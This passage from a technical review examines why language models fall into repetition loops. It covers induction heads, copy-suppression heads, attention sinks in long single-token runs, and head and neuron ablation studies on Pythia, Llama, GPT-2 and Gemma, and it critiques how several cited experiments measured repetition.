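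With few copies in the context and $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs in both conditions still contained repetition, but the wording changed a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the greedy loop fell below 0.5 in both conditions and below 0.25 in the natural one. With several copies in the context, prompted loops kept their wording even at high values of $p$. Natural loops also tended to go on repeating, but with more varied wording. (The paper's closing discussion describes prompted loops as the ones whose wording changes, which its own results contradict.)

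One natural prompt was the line "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download". Under greedy decoding, the model continued with a similar line about Mortal Kombat and repeated that. With $p = 0.2$ it repeated a Justice League line instead, and with $p = 1$ it didn't loop. When the prompt contained the Mortal Kombat line twice, the model kept repeating it at every setting.

Average probabilities can hide why one loop is easier to change than another. If 24 tokens in a 25-token cycle have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average is 0.96, but the chance of completing the cycle under plain sampling is only about 24%. A natural loop could therefore look as firmly established as a prompted one by its average, yet contain a token where the text can easily leave the loop.

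The changed wording suggests that a natural prompt can make repetition likely without determining what gets repeated. In the film example, the model may have treated the text as a page of near-identical download links, where one repeated line is about as plausible as another. Repetition could then start without induction heads, but they might still contribute later, because once sampling has produced a new line, they can copy that line too.

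### Loops during training

Mahaut and Franzon draw the contrast more sharply in the November version. They report that prompted repetition uses attention heads that gradually specialise during training, whereas natural repetition appears early in training, has no defined circuit and occurs with heavy attention to uninformative tokens. These features of natural repetition fit the strong version of the fallback account.

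Timing could give a decisive test, because induction heads form at a predictable stage of training and can't cause loops that appear before it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that a simple equation predicts this stage from only the batch size (how many texts a model processes between updates to its weights) and the length of those texts, regardless of the model's size.

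But induction heads form early as well. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, they appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. If they formed at the same point in Pythia, which was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, they would be in place within the first 2% of training, so natural loops could appear early and still come after them.

Even if natural loops appear before induction heads do, the finished model may produce them differently. Early in training, a network has learned little beyond which words are common and which tend to follow which, so under greedy decoding it would loop for the same reason as the one-token decoder described earlier. Once induction heads form, they could cause the loops instead, and the output might look much the same. Early loops would therefore show that a transformer can loop without induction heads, but not how often a trained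 one does.

Attention to uninformative tokens is also ambiguous. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight still goes somewhere, often to a token with little content. Heavy attention to such tokens may therefore only mean that many heads are idle. That is consistent with a loop that doesn't involve copying, though it doesn't identify what produces the next token. It is also consistent with copying, since a few heads could be copying while most others are idle.

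Together, the two versions are consistent with a loop that begins without a definite circuit and brings in copying heads after about two cycles. The April discussion gives some support to this, suggesting that the two kinds of loop may become more alike in later cycles. If so, "no defined circuit" would describe how natural loops start better than how they persist. However, L8H12 still behaves differently in the two conditions late in the loop, which is evidence against complete convergence.

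### Heads that push against copying

Attention heads can also oppose copying outside loops. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that does this. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, if earlier layers predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and", the head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, making "war" more likely. The researchers estimate that this mechanism explains about 77% of the head's effect on the model.

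Suppression heads would explain why opposition grows during a prompted loop. Each cycle makes the next token of the loop more probable in the earlier layers, which gives these heads more to suppress. Mahaut and Franzon did not test whether their opposing heads work this way. They suggest that the heads may suppress competing procedures or continuations, but say their exact role is uncertain.

A little arithmetic shows how a loop can survive growing opposition. Suppose that all other components together give the loop token a lead of $C$ logits over its nearest rival, and that suppression heads take back a fraction $k$ of it. The remaining lead is

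$$C - kC = (1-k)\,C.$$

The loop token's remaining lead is $(1-k)C$, so it grows with $C$ as long as $k$ is below 1. With $k = 0.4$, if $C$ rises from 5 to 10 logits, suppression doubles from 2 to 4, but the lead also doubles, from 3 to 6. The odds in favour of the loop token then rise from about 20 to 1 to about 400 to 1. Greedy decoding would choose the loop token in both cases.

Training is likely to keep $k$ below 1 in most contexts. Copying usually improves predictions of human text, as Yan and colleagues found, so suppression that regularly cancelled it would make the model worse. Weaker suppression helps by correcting overconfident copying. If the opposing heads do this, they would make the model less confident during prompted loops without ending them.

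The translated predictions may also misrepresent heads that suppress tokens. The map is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it could learn that strong suppression of a token usually means the model is about to write it. The head would then appear to support the token it suppresses. Heads without negative contrasts may therefore also oppose the loop, and the lack of clear opposition in natural loops is weaker evidence than it seems that no heads oppose them.

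### When a long run breaks down

Repeating a single token is the simplest loop, with $n = 1$, and it should suit induction heads well. In a run of "the", every "the" but the final one is followed by another, so a head that copies what followed the previous match will always produce "the". Yet when a user asks a language model to repeat one word, it often does so for a while and then switches to unrelated text.

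Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the attention sink, the first token of a text, which receives far more attention than its content justifies. Sinks help models write fluently, probably because they give heads somewhere harmless to put spare attention. In LLaMA-2, a sink forms in two steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the opening token. Heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the opening token has only itself to attend to, which makes its output distinctive.
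2. Soon afterwards, one or two feed-forward neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. Heads in later layers then attend to it strongly.

A long run of one token disrupts the first step. Suppose a text has $m$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of the same token. Attention produces a weighted average of value vectors, and in the first layer all the copies have the same one, $v$. The weights shrink as the text gets longer, so the ordinary tokens together receive at most

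$$\frac{m\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

of the attention, where $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model. As $n$ grows, this goes to zero and the average approaches $v$. That is exactly what the first layer would compute if the token stood alone at the start of a text. The model therefore treats the repeated tokens as opening tokens, and they become sinks as well. Yona and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the whole model computes the same thing at the end of the run as it would for that single token on its own.

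Real models reach this state after different numbers of copies, reported as 450 for LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 for LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 for Mistral-7B and 4,000 for Llama-3-8B. In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks, so the number of copies can't be the only factor.

To test the second step, they set the sink neurons to zero. The unusually large activations then shrank, both at the first token and along the run. They also tried a milder fix that holds the neurons at their ordinary values everywhere except the first token. This fix changed benchmark scores by less than two percentage points in the three models they tested. Sample outputs suggest that it prevents the switch to unrelated text, but the researchers gave no success rate. So the evidence that the neurons create extra sinks is stronger than the evidence that those sinks explain every failure to keep repeating.

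Given the word "as" 50 times, Pythia-12B wrote a passage about 3D printing. This case may need another explanation, because the four models all needed far more repeats and Pythia is not among the models in which the researchers identified sink neurons.

The copying account by itself does not predict that a run of one token will break down after hundreds or thousands of copies. It is consistent with this result if induction heads sustain the run until the extra attention sinks disrupt them, but Yona and colleagues did not measure induction head activity. Their proof also doesn't cover loops of whole sentences, because the average would then mix the value vectors of many different tokens and would not approach that of a single token. Mahaut and Franzon excluded one-token cycles, and their outputs of up to 300 tokens could fit only about twelve cycles of average length.

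### Attention is not influence

Inside a loop, many heads will attend to an earlier match, regardless of how they use it. *Repetition Neurons* compares induction heads with what it calls self-finding heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token and so don't directly read the token that came next. In some models, both types are most common in the same layers as certain repetition neurons. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes many heads in early layers that attend only to tokens identical to the current one. Other heads in that study attended to the repeated token, to its predicted successor, or to the whole repeated sequence.

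A short loop can make a head look like an induction head when it does no matching. In a b c d e c d e, the next token should be c, and the most recent c is two places before the final e. A head that always attends two places back would therefore attend to the correct token for as long as the loop lasted. On ordinary text, the same head would not follow repeats. This is one reason prefix-matching tests use long random sequences instead of loops.

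In later layers, the vector at each position also contains information that heads in earlier layers added from other positions. A head that attends to an earlier c might therefore pass on the topic of the sentence, or the fact that the text is repeating, instead of the c itself. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* also found that the heads that attend to repeats are often not the ones whose activations best distinguish repetitive text from other text, and suggests that heads focused on repetition lose much of the surrounding context.

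A head that copies the right token may still not matter to the loop. Suppose the loop token leads the next most likely token by 4 logits, and an induction head contributes 1 logit to that lead. Without the head, the lead is 3 and greedy decoding still picks the same token. If the head contributed 5 logits, removing it would put the other token ahead and end the loop. The head's attention weights could be identical in both cases.

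## What happens to loops when induction heads are disabled

Unlike inspecting attention weights, disabling a head can show whether a loop depends on it. Three experiments have disabled or weakened induction heads, with conflicting results. Disabling them made loops rarer in Llama-3.1-8B but made GPT-2 Small's output more repetitive. The third study weakened the heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reported better control over repetition, but its first author has since withdrawn the study.

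| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 100 texts that had already looped | Requests to repeat a word | Ordinary prompts |
| **Intervention** | Top 3% of heads off from the onset of the loop | Induction heads scaled down during generation | Top six heads off |
| **Measure** | Ten-token sequences recurring at regular intervals | Control over the requested repetition | Repeated tokens within 20-token windows |
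| **Result** | Sharp drop in loops | Better control | More repetition |

### Switching heads off as a loop begins

Doan and colleagues studied natural loops in texts generated by Llama-3.1-8B. The model sampled the first ten tokens of each text and generated the rest greedily, up to 200 tokens. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence occurred three times at regular intervals within 100 tokens. In 100 repetitive texts, the researchers set the attention weights of chosen heads to zero from the onset of the repetition, so that those heads contributed nothing.

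Disabling the 3% of heads that scored highest on prefix matching sharply reduced the number of texts that looped. Disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat. When the researchers disabled more than 3% of the induction heads, repetition came back. They ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, but they discuss only the Llama-3.1 results.

The choice of texts helps to explain why removing random heads had an effect. Every text looped in the intact model, so the count started at 100 out of 100 and could only fall. With greedy decoding, one changed token can change the rest of the output, so almost any damage to the model would appear to reduce looping. The random-head control corrects for this only if removing 31 random heads disrupts the model about as much as removing 31 induction heads, but removing random heads probably disrupts it less.

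Doan and colleagues found a large difference in their own classification tests. They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to tell letter strings like "XHXH" from strings with no pattern. The two classes were equally common, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two classes' changes in recall (the share of each class labelled correctly).

| Heads disabled | Change on patterned strings | Change on unpatterned strings | Average |
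|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by prefix matching | −3 points | −44 points | −23 points |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | −77 points | +15 points | −31 points |
| Random 3% | −3 points | −5 points | −4 points |

With the top 1% disabled, the model still recognised patterned strings but got many more unpatterned ones wrong. With 3% disabled, it did the opposite. So even on a simple task, disabling more induction heads can change which kind of error the model makes. In a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, disabling induction heads reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing (Crosbie and Shutova, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*).

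These results confirm that the chosen heads matter for using patterns in the prompt, so disabling them removes much more than the model's tendency to loop. The model may stop repeating a sentence because it can no longer copy it, or because it can no longer track the names and phrases the sentence depends on.

Doan and colleagues interpret the rebound as a sign that only a small subset of heads is responsible for repetition. That would explain why disabling more heads does not reduce repetition further, but not why repetition increases again. If the responsible heads are already off, disabling irrelevant ones should leave the number of loops low. Something else must be causing the added repetition. Damage to the model is a plausible cause, because the researchers saw broken output in the classification tests.

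The timing of the intervention also limits what the drop can show. A text needs three occurrences of a sequence to count as repetitive, and the researchers disabled the heads when the repetition was only beginning. Mahaut and Franzon found that two heads in Pythia began to support natural loops strongly only once the context held two copies. If Llama behaves similarly, the intervention prevented many loops from becoming established. It may well not break a loop that has already run for ten cycles, because the probability of each token would by then be much higher.

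### Turning induction heads down

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that induction heads come to dominate the model's output, which is the strongest version of the copying account. Shuxun Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, seven months after its release, with the comment "Need to be refined". The comment doesn't identify an error, but several parts of the argument have visible problems.

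The paper measures dominance with a toxicity ratio, the induction heads' share of the heads' total causal influence on the output:

$$\text{toxicity ratio} = \frac{\text{influence of induction heads}}{\text{influence of all attention heads}}.$$

The threshold for toxicity is 0.65. When the researchers asked models to repeat a word, the ratio rose.

The induction heads' share does not establish whether a loop needs them. If they add 3 logits to the loop token's lead over its nearest rival and all other heads add 1, their share is 75%, above the threshold. Without them, the loop token still leads by 1, so greedy decoding continues the loop. If the other heads instead subtract 2 logits, the induction heads' share of the total absolute contribution is 60%, below the threshold. Removing them would nevertheless end the loop, because the loop token would trail by 2.

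The task also limits what the experiment shows about natural loops, which occur without any instruction to repeat. The prompts asked for repetition, and the researchers filled in the first eight tokens of the answer. A model that copies a word under these conditions is following the prompt, and induction heads should contribute heavily to a correct answer. The model would fail by continuing past the requested number of repetitions, which depends on whether it keeps count and produces the marker that ends its answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic copying tasks they used to identify induction heads may not reflect natural repetition.

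#### What the proofs assume

The paper's informal proofs do not fill this gap. They show that the model repeats if the induction heads' contribution outweighs that of the other heads, but at two points they assume this dominance, which the theory was supposed to explain.

A more useful derivation could start from how attention works. Suppose an induction head gives every matching position a score $a$ higher than any other position. The context holds $L$ tokens of ordinary text, followed by a loop of length $n$ that offers $m$ matching positions. Counting $n-1$ other loop tokens for each match, the head's attention to the matches is

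$$\frac{m\,e^a}{m\,e^a + m(n-1) + L}.$$

With $L = 100$, $n = 10$ and $a = 5$, one match receives 58% of the attention, two together receive 72% and five together receive 84%. The matches' share never exceeds 94%, however long the loop runs, because each cycle adds nine other tokens along with the new match.

Even a simple induction head should promote repetition more strongly over the first few cycles and then level off, much as the probabilities do in the repetition experiments. This supports part of the toxicity theory, but it doesn't show that the heads dominate the model's output, because that also depends on how strongly they write to the residual stream and what the rest of the model contributes.

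#### What the scaling shows

To weaken the heads, Wang and colleagues multiplied their output by

$$\frac{1}{\log(t+c)},$$

where $t$ is the generation step and $c$ is a constant. They reported that this restored control over repetition while a constant factor of 0.5 did not. But one of their results fits this description poorly. Against a request for 512, they report 118.9, although the text describes the model as following the request accurately.

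The comparison with 0.5 doesn't show that the factor has to change over time. If the logarithm is natural, the factors are as follows.

| Step | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| 500 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.160 |

With $c=2$, the factor drops below 0.5 at step 6 and reaches about 0.2 at step 100, so for most of a long answer this method weakens the heads much more than halving them does. A constant factor of 0.2 might have worked just as well.

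The reported effect of $c$ is also puzzling. According to the paper, $c=1$ suppresses repetition too weakly, $c=10$ restricts the heads so much that in-context learning suffers, and $c=2$ is the best compromise. (One passage gives 10 as the optimal value, but the accompanying results use 2.) Yet the three settings are almost identical by step 100, so either the difference arises in the first few dozen tokens or the outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to $c$.

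The researchers also checked whether scaling harmed ordinary text, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. It rose slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25 with the logarithmic method and to 2.31 with constant halving. But the logarithmic method weakened the heads more after the first few steps, so it should have raised perplexity more if both methods applied to the same heads throughout. Perplexity is also a poor test of what induction heads contribute, since most tokens in ordinary prose can be predicted without them. The paper lists as a limitation that suppressing these heads may weaken in-context learning.

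The paper still supports the claim that strong copying heads can sustain repetition that a prompt asks for, which few researchers would dispute. It gives little evidence that these heads cause loops that arise without such a request.

### More repetition without the heads

An independent researcher working with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) found the opposite of what the copying account predicts. The project began with the prompt "The capital of India is", which the intact model continued with "home". With its induction heads disabled, the model instead repeated "India" from the prompt.

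The researcher then measured local repetition by counting repeated tokens in windows of 20 and averaging over many windows. Disabling the top six induction heads raised the score by 0.31, while disabling other heads chosen at random lowered it by 0.02. If the score is the share of tokens that had already appeared in the window, the increase means about six more repeated tokens in every 20. The effect was largest with three to five heads disabled and shrank as more were disabled. The increase was smaller in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters.

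Disabling one head at a time usually did little, so the effect came from disabling several together. Restoring the original activations in the damaged model reversed about 97% of the change. This is a useful check on the experiment but adds little evidence about the mechanism, because restoring disabled heads largely undoes the intervention.

The new repetition in the opening example can't come from a loss of induction in the strict sense. No word in "The capital of India is" occurs twice, so the final "is" has no earlier match and an induction head has nothing to copy. The disabled heads must have been doing something else on that prompt, or removing them must have disturbed later components.

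Heads that oppose copying, like the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, are one possible explanation. Removing such a head, or disrupting its inputs, would make the model repeat words from its context more often. If the researcher selected the six heads by attention alone, some of them might have been opposing repetition.

A more general explanation is that induction heads supply information about the names, topics and phrases in the context, and without them the model relies more on words that are common in any text. This is close to the fallback account. The model's predictions also became less certain overall, as that account would suggest, but the increase in entropy was very small and the researcher did not consider it an explanation.

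### Explaining the disagreement

The two experiments that disabled heads measured different things, and this alone could produce opposite results. A perfect loop of 25 different tokens, about the average length in the larger Pythia models, has zero local repetition because no window of 20 tokens contains a repeat. Doan and colleagues would count the same text as a loop, because their criterion can detect cycles of up to 45 tokens.

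Short cycles create the reverse problem. Suppose a model keeps writing "India is the capital of India.", with each word and the full stop as single tokens. The cycle has seven tokens, six of them different, so 14 tokens in a window of 20 repeat an earlier one. Shuffling the 20 tokens gives the same score, although the result is gibberish and no longer a loop. If an intervention replaced long exact loops with irregular stuttering, the output would therefore score better on the Llama measure and worse on the GPT-2 measure.

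The experiments also started from different texts. The Llama experiment used only texts that were certain to loop, so disabling heads could reduce the number of loops but not increase it. The GPT-2 experiment used prompts from several categories without selecting for loops, so repetition could rise or fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that disabling induction heads stops 70 out of 100 natural loops but makes 300 out of 900 other texts repetitive. The heads could then sustain loops in the intact model even though the damaged model repeats itself more overall.

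It also matters when the heads were disabled. Doan and colleagues left Llama intact until the loop began, so its topic and wording were already in place. In GPT-2, the heads were missing while the model was writing the text that might have led to a loop. The Llama experiment is therefore better for studying whether loops persist, and the GPT-2 experiment for studying whether repetition can start without the strongest induction heads. It seems that it can, though the score doesn't show how much of this repetition took the form of loops.

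The proportion of disabled heads can't explain the conflicting results. Six of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads are about 4%, close to the 3% disabled in the Llama experiment, yet repetition peaked in GPT-2 at a proportion where it had dropped sharply in Llama. Model size may explain some of the difference, since repetition increased less in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small. A larger model might have more ways to continue sensibly after losing a few heads. But repetition still increased in both GPT-2 models, and two small models are too few to predict that the effect would reverse at 8 billion parameters.

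Nor do two induction heads necessarily have the same effect on a loop. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in which match they attend to when the current token has several earlier occurrences. Consider the text

a b d a c a c a

Suppose the token A was first followed by B, but the model is now in a loop where A is followed by C. An induction head that prefers recent matches attends to C and supports the loop, while one that prefers the earliest match attends to B and pushes the model out of the loop. Both heads would score well on a test where every match has the same successor, such as one using repeated random sequences. Disabling both at once could strengthen or weaken the loop, depending on which head had more influence.

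#### The effect of zeroing a head

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results, as they did in an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The experiment measured a sparse-autoencoder feature that activated when a word occurred for the second time. Zeroing one attention head's output reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing that output with its average raised the activation by 7%. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that this head drives the feature.

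But the average came from prompts that all contained a repeated word, so it may have preserved the signal that zeroing removed. The disagreement therefore doesn't show which method is right. For loops, an average over ordinary, non-repetitive text would be more informative.

Doan and colleagues disabled heads by setting their output to zero, so some of the drop in loops may come from the abnormal input this gives later layers. They also zeroed random heads, which partly controls for this, but later layers may depend much more on the usual output of an induction head than on that of a randomly chosen one.

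The Llama result is moderate evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores help natural loops become established. The GPT-2 result is fairly good evidence against the stronger claim that models need their main induction heads to repeat themselves. Both conclusions could be true, but researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model to check.

### Could a loop turn into paraphrase?

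A model might also stop repeating the same words but keep repeating the same idea. For example, after "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient", it could write that ruthenium works better, then that iridium performs less well, and so on. This would count as a cure under both the definition of a loop and the ten-token criterion, although a reader would see little improvement.

This could happen if models copy wording and meaning through partly separate heads. Olsson and colleagues found a literal-copying head and a translation head in one model, which hints at such a division. If only the literal head were disabled, the model might still repeat the content of an earlier sentence but not its exact words.

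The existing experiments can't settle this. Doan and colleagues selected heads by prefix matching alone, and the translation head scored even higher on that measure than the literal one, so they may have disabled both kinds. Counting exact repeats would not have detected paraphrase in any case. Wang and colleagues also studied only token-level repetition and left repetition of meaning as an open question.

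Testing whether the model keeps paraphrasing the same idea after the literal copying heads are disabled would help separate the onset of a loop from its persistence. If it did, those heads would control the loop's wording, while something else made the model return to the idea. That would fit the natural loops in Pythia whose wording changed under sampling while the repetition continued. If the text moved on to new ideas, verbatim copying had probably kept the loop going.

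### What a clean test would need

A clean test would use one model and include prompts that lead to loops as well as prompts that don't. Researchers would disable the induction heads from the start of generation in some runs, and after one, two or ten copies of the sequence in others. Disabling them from the start would show whether loops still form, and disabling them later would show whether existing loops continue. Switching the heads back on after one cycle would show whether the loop has stopped for good or resumes as soon as copying is possible again.

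Researchers would need to score heads separately for prefix matching and copying, so that they don't group heads that suppress repeats with heads that promote them. They should also check that the model can no longer continue a repeated random sequence once the selected heads are disabled. If it still can, other heads have taken over, and a surviving loop would be little evidence for or against the idea that induction heads cause loops by copying. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different replacement values, including activations from non-repetitive text.

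The control heads should come from the same layers as the induction heads, and disabling them should do comparable general damage. One way to compare the damage is to measure how much disabling each set worsens predictions on ordinary text with few repeats, where induction heads have little to copy. If disabling 31 induction heads does as much damage there as disabling 80 other heads, 80 is the fairer number for the control. Varying the number of disabled heads would show whether the effect increases steadily or reverses, as it did in both Llama and GPT-2.

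Exact cycles, repeated meaning, the quality of the remaining text and the immediate effect on the next token all need separate measurements. For the next-token effect, the researchers could stop a looping text just before the next token and record how much disabling the heads reduces the lead of the token that would continue the loop. This avoids comparing two outputs that have already diverged. The researchers would also need more than 100 texts. If 30 out of 100 still loop, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a large drop but too large to track a modest rebound.

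Even then, disabling heads in a finished model would be a problem because later layers learned to rely on them. Şahin and colleagues avoided this particular problem by training a model to copy less from the beginning, so the other components could adapt.

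## Neurons and features that respond to repetition

Much of what induction heads write into the residual stream reaches feed-forward neurons in later layers. These neurons include the repetition neurons, which respond to loops but may or may not cause them.

A neuron that responds to repetition could be a detector, which becomes active when text repeats but does nothing to produce the next repeat, so a loop would continue without it. It could be a relay, which helps turn a copying signal from attention heads into the next token, so the loop depends on both the neuron and the heads. Or it could be a driver, which keeps a loop going even when no induction head is copying, as the dedicated-component account requires.

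### Finding repetition neurons

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 natural loops from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, three English and one Japanese. They placed the onset at the start of the second copy and gave every neuron $n$ the score

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n,$$

where $\bar{a}_n$ is the neuron's mean activation in the 30 tokens after the onset and $a_n$ is its mean activation in the 30 tokens before. Only a small number of neurons scored high. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became more and more active as the repetition went on.

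To see where such neurons lie, the researchers mapped the top 0.5% of all neurons (about 1,475 in Gemma-2B). In all four models, the last layer had the most, with a second peak in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model continue it.

The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to repetition, but not how that response affects the model's output. Some neurons resist repetition, and they could score as high as neurons that promote it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. One last-layer neuron became much more active during the second copy. When the researchers kept its activity from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%,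 which means the neuron had been making the model less confident.

The neuron writes in a direction that has little direct effect on the output layer, which makes the residual vector longer. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, and this shrinks all the logits together. If a loop token leads its nearest rival by 4 logits and every logit shrinks by a quarter, the odds in its favour drop from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Greedy decoding still picks the loop token, but sampling has a better chance of leaving the loop.

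Of the last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, this type changed most when text repeated. A ranking by $\Delta_n$ could therefore include some of them, especially since it selects so many last-layer neurons. Disabling them would do little to stop a greedy loop.

### Switching the neurons off

Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts with each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, and by up to 35% in Gemma-2B with the settings that worked best. Disabling random neurons had less effect. In one example, Gemma-2B was listing the features of a house and began repeating "The driveway?". With the top 600 repetition neurons off, it stopped listing features and continued in ordinary prose.

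The researchers conclude that these neurons cause roughly 30% of the repetition problem, but an ablation result can't be read as a share of the cause. Disabling one of two groups of neurons would stop no loops if either group could sustain them alone, and would stop every loop if both groups were needed, in which case the two shares would add up to 200%. It is safer to conclude that most of these loops could continue without the selected neurons. The ablation had an even weaker effect in Gemma-7B.

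A neuron that is active during a loop may be responding to the words themselves rather than to their repetition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, where they looked for repetition neurons in LLaMA-2-7B. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of a phrase when the model first wrote it and when the model repeated it. They took the 300 neurons that contributed most to the repeat, removed any that were also in the top 300 for the first occurrence, and set the five strongest of the rest to zero.

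This reduced the rate of repetitive Chinese-to-English translations by 8.57%. When the researchers used only neurons they had found in all four translation directions, the reductions ranged from 19% to 39%, with almost no change in translation quality. But repetition was rare to begin with. The 8.57% reduction was from about 35 to 32 repetitive translations per 10,000, and the 39% reduction, for German to English, was from 18 to 11, so these differences may reflect changes in only a few sentences.

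#### Three neurons in Gemma 4

The best evidence that a few neurons can matter comes from Gemma 4, a family of Google models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked these models for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series. The models looped even though they sampled their answers. Some answers repeated the same entry under rising list numbers, which is not strictly a loop but is clearly a related failure.

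In the model E4B, setting three of 430,080 neurons to zero reduced the number of looping answers from 18 to 2 out of 96. The researchers chose the neurons before this test, which used new random seeds and newly worded prompts. Zeroing three random neurons in the same layer left an average of about 15 looping answers. Because so few neurons were involved, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

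Interventions on neurons worked less well in the other models. In the smallest, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose it. On new prompts and seeds, it stopped five loops but started three, reducing the total only from 6 to 4. In the largest model, with 31 billion parameters, reducing the number of loops from 13 to 3 required intervening on 1,062 neurons. In a 26-billion-parameter model built differently, the researchers instead disabled three larger blocks of neurons, which did no better than disabling random blocks.

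All the loops in the final test came from rewordings of four earlier prompts, so even the E4B result may not extend far beyond these lists. The neurons may also be specific to what the model repeats. The 31-billion-parameter model often got stuck on the title "The Message" when listing episodes of *Firefly* and on "The Detail" when listing episodes of *The Wire*. Disabling only the neurons that ranked high for both prompts left 9 to 11 of 64 answers looping, down from 13. Disabling all 1,062 neurons that ranked high for either prompt left none looping.

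A component that produces repetition in general should have been among the neurons the two prompts shared. These results fit better with neurons that promote a particular answer, such as one episode title, and so contribute to the model repeating it. The rankings also varied between looping answers to the same prompt. Two lists of the top 100 neurons shared only about 10% of their entries in E4B and 20% in the largest model.

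None of the Gemma 4 edits caused a statistically detectable drop on the general benchmarks. But in E2B, the two-neuron edit that the researchers preferred made long lists less complete, so part of its success may come from changing how the model answers rather than from fixing a fault.

### Switching the neurons on

If repetition neurons drive loops, activating them in ordinary text should start a loop. Hiraoka and Inui tested this on 100 texts without loops by adding 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron from the 51st token onwards. Many of the texts became repetitive. Doing the same to random neurons also had a large effect, but it made fewer texts repetitive.

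One of these texts, about kitchen sinks, had already said that a steel drain could add "a touch of class" to a kitchen and then praised steel sinks as durable. Without intervention, Gemma-2B repeated the first point in nearly the same words, rephrased the second and moved on. With the repetition neurons activated, it finished its current sentence, then copied a sentence word for word from the text before the intervention, and kept repeating those two sentences. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that the neurons encourage the model to copy earlier text, rather than simply making certain tokens more likely.

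The neurons are unlikely to have done the copying. Each neuron writes in one fixed direction, so adding 1.0 to its activation adds the same vector at every position. That alone can't produce a sentence, which needs a different token at each step. Something else had to supply the words in the right order, most likely attention heads, because they can read the earlier sentence. The extra activation may have made the model favour a copying signal that was already there. In that case the neurons would affect how strongly the model copies, but it would still need the heads to copy.

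A fixed push could also explain why random neurons cause repetition. If it favours the same few tokens at every step, the model will tend to repeat them, whatever the neurons normally do. Strong interventions also damage the model. Activating 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B, or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, raised perplexity on ordinary text above 100, while disabling them raised it only moderately. The activation experiment is therefore good evidence that these neurons can promote repetition, but weaker evidence that they start natural loops.

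### Features that make text repeat

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to get around this by rewriting a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. To steer a model with a feature, researchers add a multiple of $d_i$ to $x$.

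Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used steering to find features that cause repetition. To choose two layers in each of three models, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". They then steered the model with every feature in those layers, one at a time, and scored its answers to questions by roughly the share of the text made up of words that occur more than once. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4 and as a common feature otherwise.

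The table gives the average scores on questions that ask for lists, with all the repetition features activated or suppressed together.

| Model and layer | No steering | Common features activated | Repetition features activated | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

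The selection method almost guarantees the large contrast between the two kinds of feature. Yao and colleagues chose repetition features because steering with them raised this score, and common features because it did not. The threshold is also close to GPT-2 Small's starting score of 0.37, so a feature needed to add only 0.03 to qualify.

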